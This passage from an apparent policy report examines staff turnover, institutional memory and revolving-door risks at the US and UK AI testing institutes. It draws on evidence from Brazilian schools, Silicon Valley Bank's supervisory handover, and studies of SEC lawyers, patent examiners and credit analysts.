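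Test scores in schools run by the town fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations relative to those in towns without a change of party, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Scores showed no effect in schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns, so a local recession or another town-wide shock is an unlikely explanation. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with minor differences in computation.

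The design isolates the effect of a change of party, which is not quite the same as the effect of losing staff. A new mayor may also change the schools' budgets or priorities. The replacements were also sudden and political, and the outgoing side had no interest in making a handover work. The Brazilian results are therefore a better guide to the effects of a government purging a testing institute than to those of a two-year contract running out.

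### Why people on short terms may learn less

In the model so far, everyone becomes fully useful in six months, however long they plan to stay. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that learning is this automatic. It studies officials who choose whether to put in the effort to gain expertise that is worth most inside the agency. Its examples include an agency's records system and the fine points of how policy gets made. An official who masters these and then loses the job has wasted much of that effort.

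Their model is a game in two periods between a legislature and an official. "Zealots" care about policy, and "slackers" care only about material rewards. Jobs outside government pay more in the second period, so slackers always leave and never bother to become experts. A zealot may stay if the legislature gives experts more discretion, meaning more freedom to shape policy. In simplified form, a zealot becomes an expert when:

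G + p × S ≥ c

Here G is what the expertise is worth to her in the first period, p is the chance that she can keep her job if she wants it, and c is the cost of learning. S is the value of a second period in office with wider discretion, minus what she would gain by leaving. If staying is worth more to her than leaving, a higher p raises the maximum cost she will accept, which is the argument for secure tenure. The argument holds only if officials also have discretion, because they have no reason to acquire expertise that makes no difference in their jobs, however secure those jobs are.

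Part of the result comes from Gailmard and Patty's assumption that gaining expertise takes more effort than even a zealot would make for a single period, so short-term officials in their model never learn. People on two-year contracts plainly do learn something. The argument also does not apply to portable skills, which the wider job market rewards. An engineer on a two-year term at a testing institute has a strong reason to get better at eliciting a model's abilities, since a lab will pay her for that skill later. She has much less reason to master the institute's old case files or learn how ministers use its findings. Short terms may therefore shift what people learn towards skills they can use in later jobs.

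Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) concluded from a model of pay and promotion that the personnel policies that keep motivated experts in public service depend heavily on whether their expertise has much value in the private sector. A scheme that works for specialists in an agency's own procedures can't simply be copied for AI engineers.

Secure tenure also has drawbacks in Gailmard and Patty's account. The experts who stay are the ones with strong views on policy, and they use their discretion to push outcomes in the direction they prefer. The legislature must therefore choose between experts with an agenda and no experts. If outside pay is too far above government pay, even the zealots leave. At a testing institute, the people willing to forgo a lab salary for ten years might well be those with the firmest opinions about how dangerous AI is. That would protect the institute from the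 companies' influence without making its staff impartial.

### The handover at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, failed in March 2023, two years after it passed from one team of government supervisors to another. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, moves a bank from its regional programme to a stricter one for large institutions when the bank's assets cross $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had grown fast, crossed that threshold in February 2021. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the move "lacked a defined plan and process". The San Francisco branch did not ask for 12 more staff until March 2021, and officials in Washington approved them in June. The old team stayed in charge until the summer to finish its annual ratings, which were satisfactory.

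By November 2021 the new supervisors had found serious weaknesses in how the bank prepared for a sudden need for cash, and they considered rating its governance as deficient. They and their superiors decided that they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the old team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They waited for another examination, and the bank received the lower rating in August 2022. Supervisors were still drafting an informal enforcement agreement when the bank collapsed.

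The handover alone does not explain the collapse. The first cause the Federal Reserve (2023) listed was the failure of the bank's board and managers to control their risks. Supervisors also told the review that policymakers had come to expect more evidence before supervisors acted against a bank, and the Federal Reserve had paused examinations early in the pandemic. The old supervisors were still at the organisation, so the new team could have asked them questions. The case is evidence about a badly planned transfer of responsibility more than about staff turnover.

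The bank's case suggests that more institutional memory is not always better. The newcomers saw the danger more clearly than the people who had known the bank for years, but the old team's recent verdict held them back. New staff at a testing institute could face the same difficulty if their predecessors had judged a lab's safeguards to be sound. To overturn that judgement quickly, they would need the original test results and the reasons for the judgement, so they could find the error without building a new case from scratch.

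## Staff and leadership turnover at the US and UK AI institutes

Most publicly recorded departures from the two institutes were by leaders, and none was clearly a lab engineer leaving at the planned end of a contract. At least one American director lost the job for political reasons, while the changes in Britain were less contentious. Neither institute publishes a turnover rate for its technical staff, whose knowledge is the hardest to replace.

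### What an evaluator has to remember

An AI evaluator relies on at least six kinds of memory, and a departure affects each of them differently.

| Kind of memory | Where it usually lies | What happens when someone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Test code | Shared software | It survives if somebody can still maintain it |
| Earlier results | Reports and logs | They survive, though the reasoning behind them may not |
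| Unwritten testing skill | Individual people | It goes with them unless they have trained colleagues |
| Access agreements | Documents signed by the government and a company | They survive, but new leaders may renegotiate them |
| A record of each lab's promises | Letters, meeting notes and recollection | Only the written part survives |
| Security clearances | Individual people, with an employer as sponsor | The successor needs a clearance of their own |

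UK AISI has made much of its test code very hard to lose by publishing it. The institute says it released its Inspect software in 2024 and added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. Former staff, academics and AI labs can all run and repair this code, so it would outlast the institute. The tests that the institute has to hide from developers are easier to lose, because they depend on its own staff.

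Old test results also remain usable. For its Trends Report, AISI drew on tests going back to November 2023, and someone who joined in 2025 could use those scores without having met the testers. Skill is harder to pass on. A team that spends two weeks improving a scaffold leaves behind the finished software, but it may not have recorded the changes that made no difference, so a successor could easily try them all again.

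Access agreements are between organisations, so they don't lapse when an employee resigns. UK AISI says the British government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. In the US, OpenAI and Anthropic have maintained a relationship with CAISI since the Biden administration. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. A Partnerships team at CAISI manages such agreements, and its members are the most likely to know what the negotiators meant by a vague clause.

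The record of what each lab has promised is probably the easiest to lose. For example, an engineer at a lab might tell a tester on a call that a weakness the tester found in a model's safeguards will be fixed before the next release. If the tester leaves without writing this down, the institute can't hold the lab to its promise, while the lab may still employ everyone it had on the call. Both institutes depend on voluntary cooperation, so pointing to a broken promise is one of the few ways they can put pressure on a lab.

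Access to the other kinds of institutional memory depends on security clearance. A new hire waiting for vetting, which can take months, cannot read the classified files, however well her predecessor kept them.

### Washington: the first team and the 2025 dismissals

The US institute began with a mix of outsiders and career officials. In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Elizabeth Kelly its first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The Commerce Department said Tabassi was a senior NIST scientist who had led development of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

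NIST later announced five more leaders. Paul Christiano, who had run a safety research team at OpenAI before founding a non-profit, became head of AI safety. The others were Adam Russell (chief vision officer), Mara Campbell (acting chief operating officer and chief of staff), Rob Reich (senior adviser) and Mark Latonero (head of international engagement).

Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and later joined Anthropic. That same month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff working on CHIPS, the federal programme that supports semiconductor manufacturing. Fortune (2025) put NIST's workforce at roughly 3,400, which would make the planned cut about 15%, and judged that the AI institute was "effectively done for anyway".

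The US institute survived the dismissals at NIST. In March, Axios counted 73 people dismissed across the agency, all probationary employees. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and none were technical staff. The count leaves out anyone who took another job while expecting to be fired, and engineers with other offers had good reason to leave.

The institute had looked especially vulnerable because most of its staff were on probation, the early period of a federal job when dismissal is easiest. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed its escape to pushback from Congress, its staff's technical expertise and general support from the technology industry. The industry that the institute was supposed to examine had therefore helped to keep it open, a form of dependence that rules about individual employees would not remove.

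Short terms also increase political risk through probation. If an agency staggers two-year terms and the first year is probationary, half of its staff are on probation at any time, compared with a quarter under four-year terms. A new agency has the same weakness regardless of term length, because almost all of its staff are recent hires.

Another round of layoffs began at the Commerce Department that October. Axios reported about 600 layoffs, citing a White House budget office filing, while a department official put the number closer to 440 and could not explain the difference. NIST was among the agencies affected, and a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals. Axios' sources feared a loss of institutional knowledge, but it is unclear from either total how many of the employees, if any, worked on AI testing.

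### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He was gone within days, and there are two accounts of what happened.

Ian Duncan of the *Washington Post* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days in the job. According to the Post's article, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and left that Thursday, and officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration.

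Writing in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and gave no reason beyond a decision to go in a different direction. The site's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated this account in July.

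The accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had started work. They are partly compatible, since people often complete their onboarding during their first days at work. The later Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, is closer to the Post's version, with a director "hired and then fired within days". The Post's explanation also fits the politics of the time. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

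If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because the frontier lab he had worked for was out of political favour. Neither account gives any sign that anyone feared he would be too gentle with his former employer. If the White House vets candidates this way, the centre could end up recruiting only from companies in favour, which would be worse for its independence than hiring from all companies.

Fall had no such history. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) traces his career through naval research, the Energy Department and three years at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. He was advising the deputy commerce secretary immediately before his appointment. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July 2026, three months after he took over.

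An official told Axios, for its *Scoop* on the resignation, that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. But in April the department's spokesman had announced Fall as "the next Director", and the statement that Mitchell quoted did not mention an interim post. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the department planned a short stay without saying so or called the post temporary afterwards because it was convenient.

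It is uncertain how many directors have left. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* called Fall the third testing chief to leave in about a year but named only Burns and Fall. MeriTalk counted two resignations in three months. Adding Kelly would make three, but over 17 months rather than about a year. If the Daily Signal is right, Burns may never have taken charge.

### Who runs the American centre now

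NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director when Fall left. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026) and was sworn in at NIST less than three weeks before Fall resigned. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks", but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that Raman was still doing both jobs.

Much of the practical authority over the centre may lie with the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. According to the same report, the administration planned to move three unnamed senior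 CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change.

Those officials would remain in government, so colleagues could still consult them. But they would work for offices whose leaders normally change with the president, where knowledge is less secure than in a standards agency. Critics told the Associated Press that findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

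None of the centre's teams was hiring at the end of September. The Associated Press mentions departures from the centre but gives no number. If those who leave are not being replaced, each departure reduces capacity indefinitely, rather than for the four months assumed in the earlier turnover model. But the teams may be full, or Raman may be leaving recruitment decisions to the next director.

### The halt to publication

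In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, named Cairncross as one of those officials. The centre was expected to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

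The halt was partial. NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, with a chart comparing the most capable Chinese and American models over time. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed the release of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, that month. NIST has since listed an item on a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, along with incident response guidance and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

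The Associated Press' statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. So is the complaint in a letter by Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, that results "are no longer being published". The letter itself quotes the centre's joint findings on Kimi K3.

The most recent dedicated evaluation of an American model on NIST's list is a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute. The British list dates the two tests of this kind, which covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, to November and December 2024. NIST's list therefore had no new evaluations of this kind for months before the June instruction, which seems to have made their absence official. The instruction also removed the prospect that CAISI would resume such reports, just as its work with the labs was expanding.

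Staff with the right clearance can presumably read an unpublished evaluation, but publishing it creates copies that no later administration can withdraw and lets new recruits study the centre's past work before their vetting is complete. Former employees can discuss published findings with their successors without worrying about what they may disclose. Outsiders can spot mistakes and check whether a developer fixed the problem that the testers found.

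A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold some results. The executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, under the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The Republican senator Ted Budd supported the security aims in a letter but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). A summary without the dangerous details would at least preserve the overall judgement.

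Joint testing also gives some protection. When the US and UK institutes evaluate a model together, staff at both learn how it was done, so if one government purges its institute or bans it from publishing, staff at the other still have that knowledge. The partnership that the two institutes announced in April 2024 also provided for transfers of experts between them.

### London: a new director and a new role for Jade Leung

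The British institute has also changed leaders, but with more continuity. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, was director in 2024. By December 2025 Adam Beaumont, from Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was interim director. In August 2026 UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete would succeed him.

De Zoete had advised the government on AI and played a key part in setting up the institute, so he arrived knowing why it worked as it did. He had also founded a technology start-up, Look After My Bills. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He had spent a decade in government departments, most recently the abolished science department.

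A larger loss of technical memory may have come a month later. Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI in 2023, when the institute was still a taskforce, and became its chief technology officer in 2024. On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would leave that job and her post as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of the month because of personal circumstances (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint a new AI adviser but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

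In about three months, the institute had a new parent department, a new director and either a vacancy or an unannounced successor in its top technical job. Leung's new role as vice-chair limits the loss of institutional memory. She can explain why the institute dropped a line of research in 2024 or what a company said at a difficult meeting, if someone thinks to ask her. But she is less likely to notice a newcomer repeating an old mistake than if she worked alongside them.

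Leung's is the best-documented case of someone staying from the early months until autumn 2026. Geoffrey Irving, a former Google DeepMind researcher, has also provided continuity. He was chief scientist by October 2024, and neither of the 2026 announcements reported a change in his position.

### Moves between the institutes and the labs

Most of the named moves were from labs to institutes. Leung came from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind, while Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, but he left some years before he joined the government. The British institute's early progress reports also mention recruits from OpenAI and DeepMind, as well as professors from Oxford and Cambridge.

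Kelly moved in the other direction, from government to industry, when she joined Anthropic. She had led the US institute when it and its British counterpart tested one of Anthropic's models, so her move is the kind that worries critics of the revolving door. It is not evidence that she treated the company leniently. Matt Clifford, whose role at Anthropic drew complaints from MPs, had advised the prime minister and was not on the British institute's testing staff.

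This imbalance probably reflects what gets publicized more than where people go. An institute has good reason to announce that it has hired someone from a famous lab, but little reason to announce that a research engineer has gone back to one. Professional networking profiles could help trace former staff, but people update them at different times, and some who work on national security leave out their employer's name.

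Headcounts do not measure turnover. The British institute had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 about two years later. That growth is consistent with 70 arrivals and no departures, or with 100 arrivals and 30 departures, which could include the entire May 2024 team.

Fast growth also weakens institutional memory, even when nobody leaves. If the UK institute's technical staff grew from 30 in May 2024 to 100, at least 70% of them would have arrived after that month, even if every earlier employee had stayed. Most of the team would know the institute's first evaluations only from files or colleagues' accounts. The US institute had more than two dozen employees in early 2025, but without a current headcount, even a rough comparison isn't possible.

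Each institute would need to publish how many technical staff left in a year and the average number it employed for anyone to calculate a proper turnover rate. Separate figures for expired contracts, resignations and dismissals would be much more useful than a single total, and the share of leavers who went to a frontier lab would also help. The American teams are so small that a detailed breakdown might identify individuals, but combining two or three years of data would reduce that risk.

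### Why people left

Burns's departure is the strongest case of a political removal, although the Daily Signal's account leaves some doubt about who ordered it. The timing of Kelly's exit suggests the change of president mattered, but she may have wanted to leave anyway. The 2025 dismissals were political in origin, and they affected the institute more by frightening staff than by reducing their number. Fall's departure can't be classified with any confidence. It was a short appointment that ended as planned if the official was right, but otherwise the reason is unknown.

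In Britain, Beaumont's departure comes closest to planned rotation, but he came from an intelligence agency and returned to it, so the government kept his expertise. The government said Leung changed roles for personal reasons, and the reorganisation in July does not explain the change.

Reorganisation has so far moved people around more than it has driven them out. The planned transfer of three officials to the White House would separate them from the teams they know, and the break-up of the British science department gave the UK institute new superiors who had to learn what it does. Both changes take up experienced staff's time, even when no one resigns.

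Low pay is not the documented cause of any of the named departures. It is more likely to matter to engineers, who can roughly double their salaries at a lab, and to candidates who turn down offers and so aren't counted as leavers. The effect of short contracts is also hard to measure, because the British institute hasn't disclosed how many of its 2024 recruits it extended, made permanent or lost.

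Longer contracts would have done little to prevent the leadership changes at the US institute. A secure term doesn't protect a director whom the White House no longer wants, and a temporary head leaves however long the engineers stay. But engineers who stay longer can keep the tests running and remember what the labs have promised when directors change.

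## Do future industry jobs make regulators more lenient?

Officials who hope to move into industry often work harder than their colleagues, but some also go easy on the firm that later hires them. Research on lawyers, bank supervisors, patent examiners and credit analysts has found both patterns, sometimes in the same people. No comparable study of people who test AI models appears to exist. Their situation resembles the riskier cases in this research, because only a few companies are likely to hire them and they test most of those companies' models.

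### What an official gains and loses by easing off

Under the human-capital hypothesis, an official who wants an industry job regulates more energetically, to build up skills and show them to employers. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, she goes easy on firms that might hire her. Both hypotheses concern a single choice. In simplified form, she eases off on a firm only if:

B > H + q × F

B is the extra future pay the official can expect from the firm's goodwill. H is the future pay she loses by passing up a chance to show her skill. F is the penalty if she is caught, such as losing her job, and q is the chance of being caught. An official who takes pride in her work has another reason not to be lenient. Supporters of the human-capital hypothesis think H is usually large compared with B, while supporters of the rent-seeking hypothesis think B usually exceeds H and the expected penalty, qF,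 combined.

The argument for a large H draws heavily on Che (1995), *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*. In Che's theoretical model, what an official learns to qualify for an industry job can also make her better at regulating. She may also regulate more aggressively to prove her ability to firms. If firms hire former officials for their technical knowledge, officials have a reason to acquire it, but if firms want influence over the agency, officials do better to spend their time making friends there.

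Che even saw a possible benefit in the prospect of corrupt deals. An official must find wrongdoing before she has anything to trade, so she has a reason to look harder, and the deal may fall through after she finds it. Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, concluded that staggered terms and later industry jobs can improve the performance of public utilities when regulators and managers can respond to each other's past conduct.

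According to Brezis and Weiss (1997), a firm will try to capture a regulator if it would gain more from lax regulation than the capture would cost. Where open bribes are too dangerous, a well-paid later job can serve as an implicit bribe. If the firm would have wanted to hire the official anyway, the bribe costs it almost nothing.

Some officials explicitly trade favorable treatment for a future job. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) describe Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official who was jailed for nine months for inflating the price of an aircraft lease from Boeing, her future employer. But a firm doesn't have to propose a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that visibly hiring former regulators can be enough to signal that the firm rewards leniency.

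The number of possible employers also matters, because leniency earns an official goodwill at one firm, while a reputation for skill helps her at all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that easing off on one firm adds $60,000 to her expected future pay, but the weaker record reduces it by $5,000 for each other firm that might hire her. With 20 other firms she would lose $100,000, so easing off would be a mistake even if nobody could catch her. With four she would lose only $20,000, and deterring her would take an expected penalty of more than $40,000. Leniency reduces her expected pay from the other firms only if they can see her record.

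### Officials who were tougher before they left

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, regularly leave for private law firms, including firms that defend companies against the SEC. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. If SEC lawyers commonly went easy on companies to win future jobs, those who later joined private firms should have been more lenient than their colleagues while still at the SEC.

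The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. They did not count victories because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can be strict or lenient.

As a group, lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the rest, though they obtained larger damages in cases where the SEC collected any. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. A move from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in how often a firm does this work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The firms with the most use for SEC experience had therefore hired the tougher lawyers, as the human-capital hypothesis predicts.

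Talent might explain part of this, since the best lawyers could both achieve the toughest outcomes and attract the best job offers. The results held when deHaan and colleagues accounted for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving. They added that the SEC gets tougher enforcement from these lawyers whether the cause is talent or effort.

They also found some signs of rent-seeking. Cases led to criminal proceedings less often when the SEC lawyers handling them worked at the Washington headquarters, close to senior officials, and later joined specialist firms. The SEC also collected lower damages when the defending law firms had hired many of its former lawyers. The lower damages may come from influence that former staff use after leaving rather than favours they do beforehand. Many former staff keep dealing with the agency. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth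 School of Business cites a count of 789 notices in five years from former staff saying they planned to represent outside companies before the SEC.

The SEC does not disclose which investigations it dropped, so these data would not show a favour that kept a company out of court altogether. To address this, deHaan and colleagues looked at scandals with heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice but to bring charges and a lenient lawyer could only have softened the case later. They found no sign that lawyers had done so.

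The study also can't show how officials treat a firm that is about to employ them, because none of the lawyers in it joined a law firm they had opposed in a case. This limit matters more for AI testers who might join a lab they have tested.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses a much larger sample: 34,064 online career profiles, after removing duplicates, of people who had worked for US banking regulators. More officials left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and the number of people joining the regulators rose even more. If officials were getting jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left at those times.

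Lucca and colleagues think this fits an explanation called regulatory schooling, in which people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and later sell that knowledge. But officials who profit from complexity have a reason to favour unnecessarily complicated rules.

This evidence is indirect, and the researchers called it "admittedly naïve to some extent". They compared departures with the amount of enforcement in each state and year, but did not measure how individual regulators had treated particular banks. Strict enforcement could also lead banks to recruit compliance staff from the regulator, regardless of how those people had behaved there. The profiles do show that stints in bank regulation have become shorter. About 88% of people who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

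Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied US financial firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. On the day a hire was announced, the firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry, or 0.8% when the recruit became a board member or one of the top three executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain. Investors could have been hoping for either expertise or favours, so the price rise alone doesn't support one hypothesis over the other.

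In the quarter after the appointment, firm-specific share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5% of its average, and the firms relied less on borrowed money. A firm that had secured protection from its regulator would have had less reason to become more cautious. Shive and Forster also found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after the appointment. They could count only public actions, though, and much bank supervision is confidential. They concluded that any exchange of favours between firms and regulators was not flagrant.

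Evidence on the most senior officials also points towards tougher enforcement. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) studied the heads of 50 federal agencies from 2000 to 2022. About 64% of them moved to the private sector after stepping down. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who had moved between government and business, and the total value of those actions was 486% higher. These heads were also 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-median complexity, which fits the concern about schooling.

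The comparison seems to combine people who came from industry with people who went there later, so it does not isolate the effect of hoping for an industry job. Agency heads are also much less involved in individual cases than the staff who investigate those cases.

### Favours for the firm that does the hiring

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention should get a patent. Many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years, examiners typically earn about $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

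Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or roughly 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications. Examiners picking easy applications cannot explain this result, because the patent office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm, so neither a generous examiner nor an unusually good law firm can explain the difference.

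A subtler explanation is that an examiner admires a firm's applications and wants to work there for that reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann set out the problem in an equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is the protection an examiner gives a firm and x is how much she wants to work there. The last two terms are the protection she honestly thinks the firm deserves, and η is the part of that opinion that may be related to her wish to work there. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. If researchers mistook η for θx, they would interpret her honest admiration of the firm as favouritism.

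Several results make it unlikely that patent examiners favoured their future employers out of admiration. Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal area as their future employer. In the strictest comparison, leniency rose by 5 percentage points for these neighbours and about 8.5 for the eventual employer. Leniency towards eventual employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private-sector job growth, but only 7.4 in weak years. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, the areas where they tended to find jobs, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

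The favours lowered the quality of decisions. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, a common measure of an invention's importance. Yet overall, patents granted by examiners who later left received about 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. These examiners seem to have been better than average at the job, except when dealing with firms they might join. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that such favours require no agreement, since people avoid annoying someone who may soon decide whether to hire them.

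Credit rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts face a similar temptation because they grade the debt of firms that may employ them. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) concluded that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but found no inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation, which they call modest.

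Kempf (2019) found a more favourable result in *The Job Rating Game*, a study of 245 analysts at Moody's, one of the large rating agencies. She examined 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (loans bundled together and sold to investors) issued between 2000 and 2009. She measured accuracy mainly by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that underwrote such debt.

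Kempf then asked whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts work harder, or whether banks hired the most talented ones. Her first test used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, which were unrelated to any one analyst's ability. Her second used the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. Both tests compared analysts with themselves over time. A rise of one standard deviation in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. This is the best available evidence that H can be large.

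Kempf also found that analysts did favours for future employers. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, though optimism in general did not help them get a bank job. According to a ProMarket article on her study, analysts also became worse at rating their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's.

### Why the findings differ

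Much of the disagreement comes from the comparisons that researchers made.

| Study | Possible next employer | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | Law firms, none of which the lawyer had opposed in a case | SEC lawyers with other SEC lawyers | Future specialists were tougher |
| Lucca and colleagues | The private sector in general | Periods and states with more or less enforcement | More people left when enforcement was strict |
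| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Law firms that file patents | An examiner's treatment of different firms | Examiners favoured future employers |
| Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia | Firms the analyst had rated | Ratings of future employers and of other firms | Analysts favoured future employers |
| Kempf | Investment banks | Analysts with each other, and one bank's deals with others' | Job prospects improved accuracy, but favouring one bank helped to get a job there |

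An official can be tougher than her colleagues in general and still be lenient toward one firm. Researchers who compare officials with each other will mostly detect the general toughness, while those who compare how one official treats different firms can detect the leniency. The two studies that could test for both patterns, one of patent examiners and one of Moody's analysts, found general toughness along with leniency toward particular firms.

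The effect also depends on the next employer's interests. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more business when the SEC is strict, so it has good reason to hire people who can build a tough case. A law firm that files patents has happier clients when examiners approve applications. An investment bank may want both accurate analysts to help design its products and high ratings for its own deals, which would explain why Kempf found evidence for both hypotheses.

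Regulators can use their skill to attract job offers only if employers can see it. Court records in SEC cases list the lawyers, and an inaccurate credit rating becomes obvious when borrowers default. At the patent office, the examiner's name appears on the cover of each official letter, next to the law firm's name and address. The firm therefore knows who made the decision, but other employers have less reason to follow that examiner's record.

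Researchers can also only study decisions that leave a record. Leniency may be easiest in decisions that attract little attention, such as not opening an investigation or granting an approval slightly faster. Duchin and Wang cite Katic and Kim, who found that firms got quicker approvals from the US Department of Agriculture before appointing its former officials. Emery and Faccio cite Tenekedjieva, who found that insurance commissioners who later joined the industry had been lenient in their financial oversight. Officials who kept their pay just below the level that triggers limits on later jobs also pursued fewer enforcement actions, according to ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023).

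Emery and Faccio's study is one of the broadest, but it measures success in winning government contracts rather than regulators' leniency. They traced 420,153 people in senior corporate positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018 and looked for earlier work at 187 US executive agencies. More than half of the firms had at least one person who had worked at an agency. After a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its yearly chance of winning a government contract was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. Appointing people who had been out of government for longer brought no such gain, which suggests that the gain came from up-to-date knowledge or contacts.

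A firm's chance of winning a contract was also 75% higher in the year before it appointed a former official. Officials may have done favours for firms that then rewarded them, but a firm may equally have recruited someone to help carry out a contract it had just won. Emery and Faccio favour knowledge as the main explanation. Any benefit to the public had a cost, though, because firms became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after the appointment, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger. None of these figures measures how strictly officials inspected companies.

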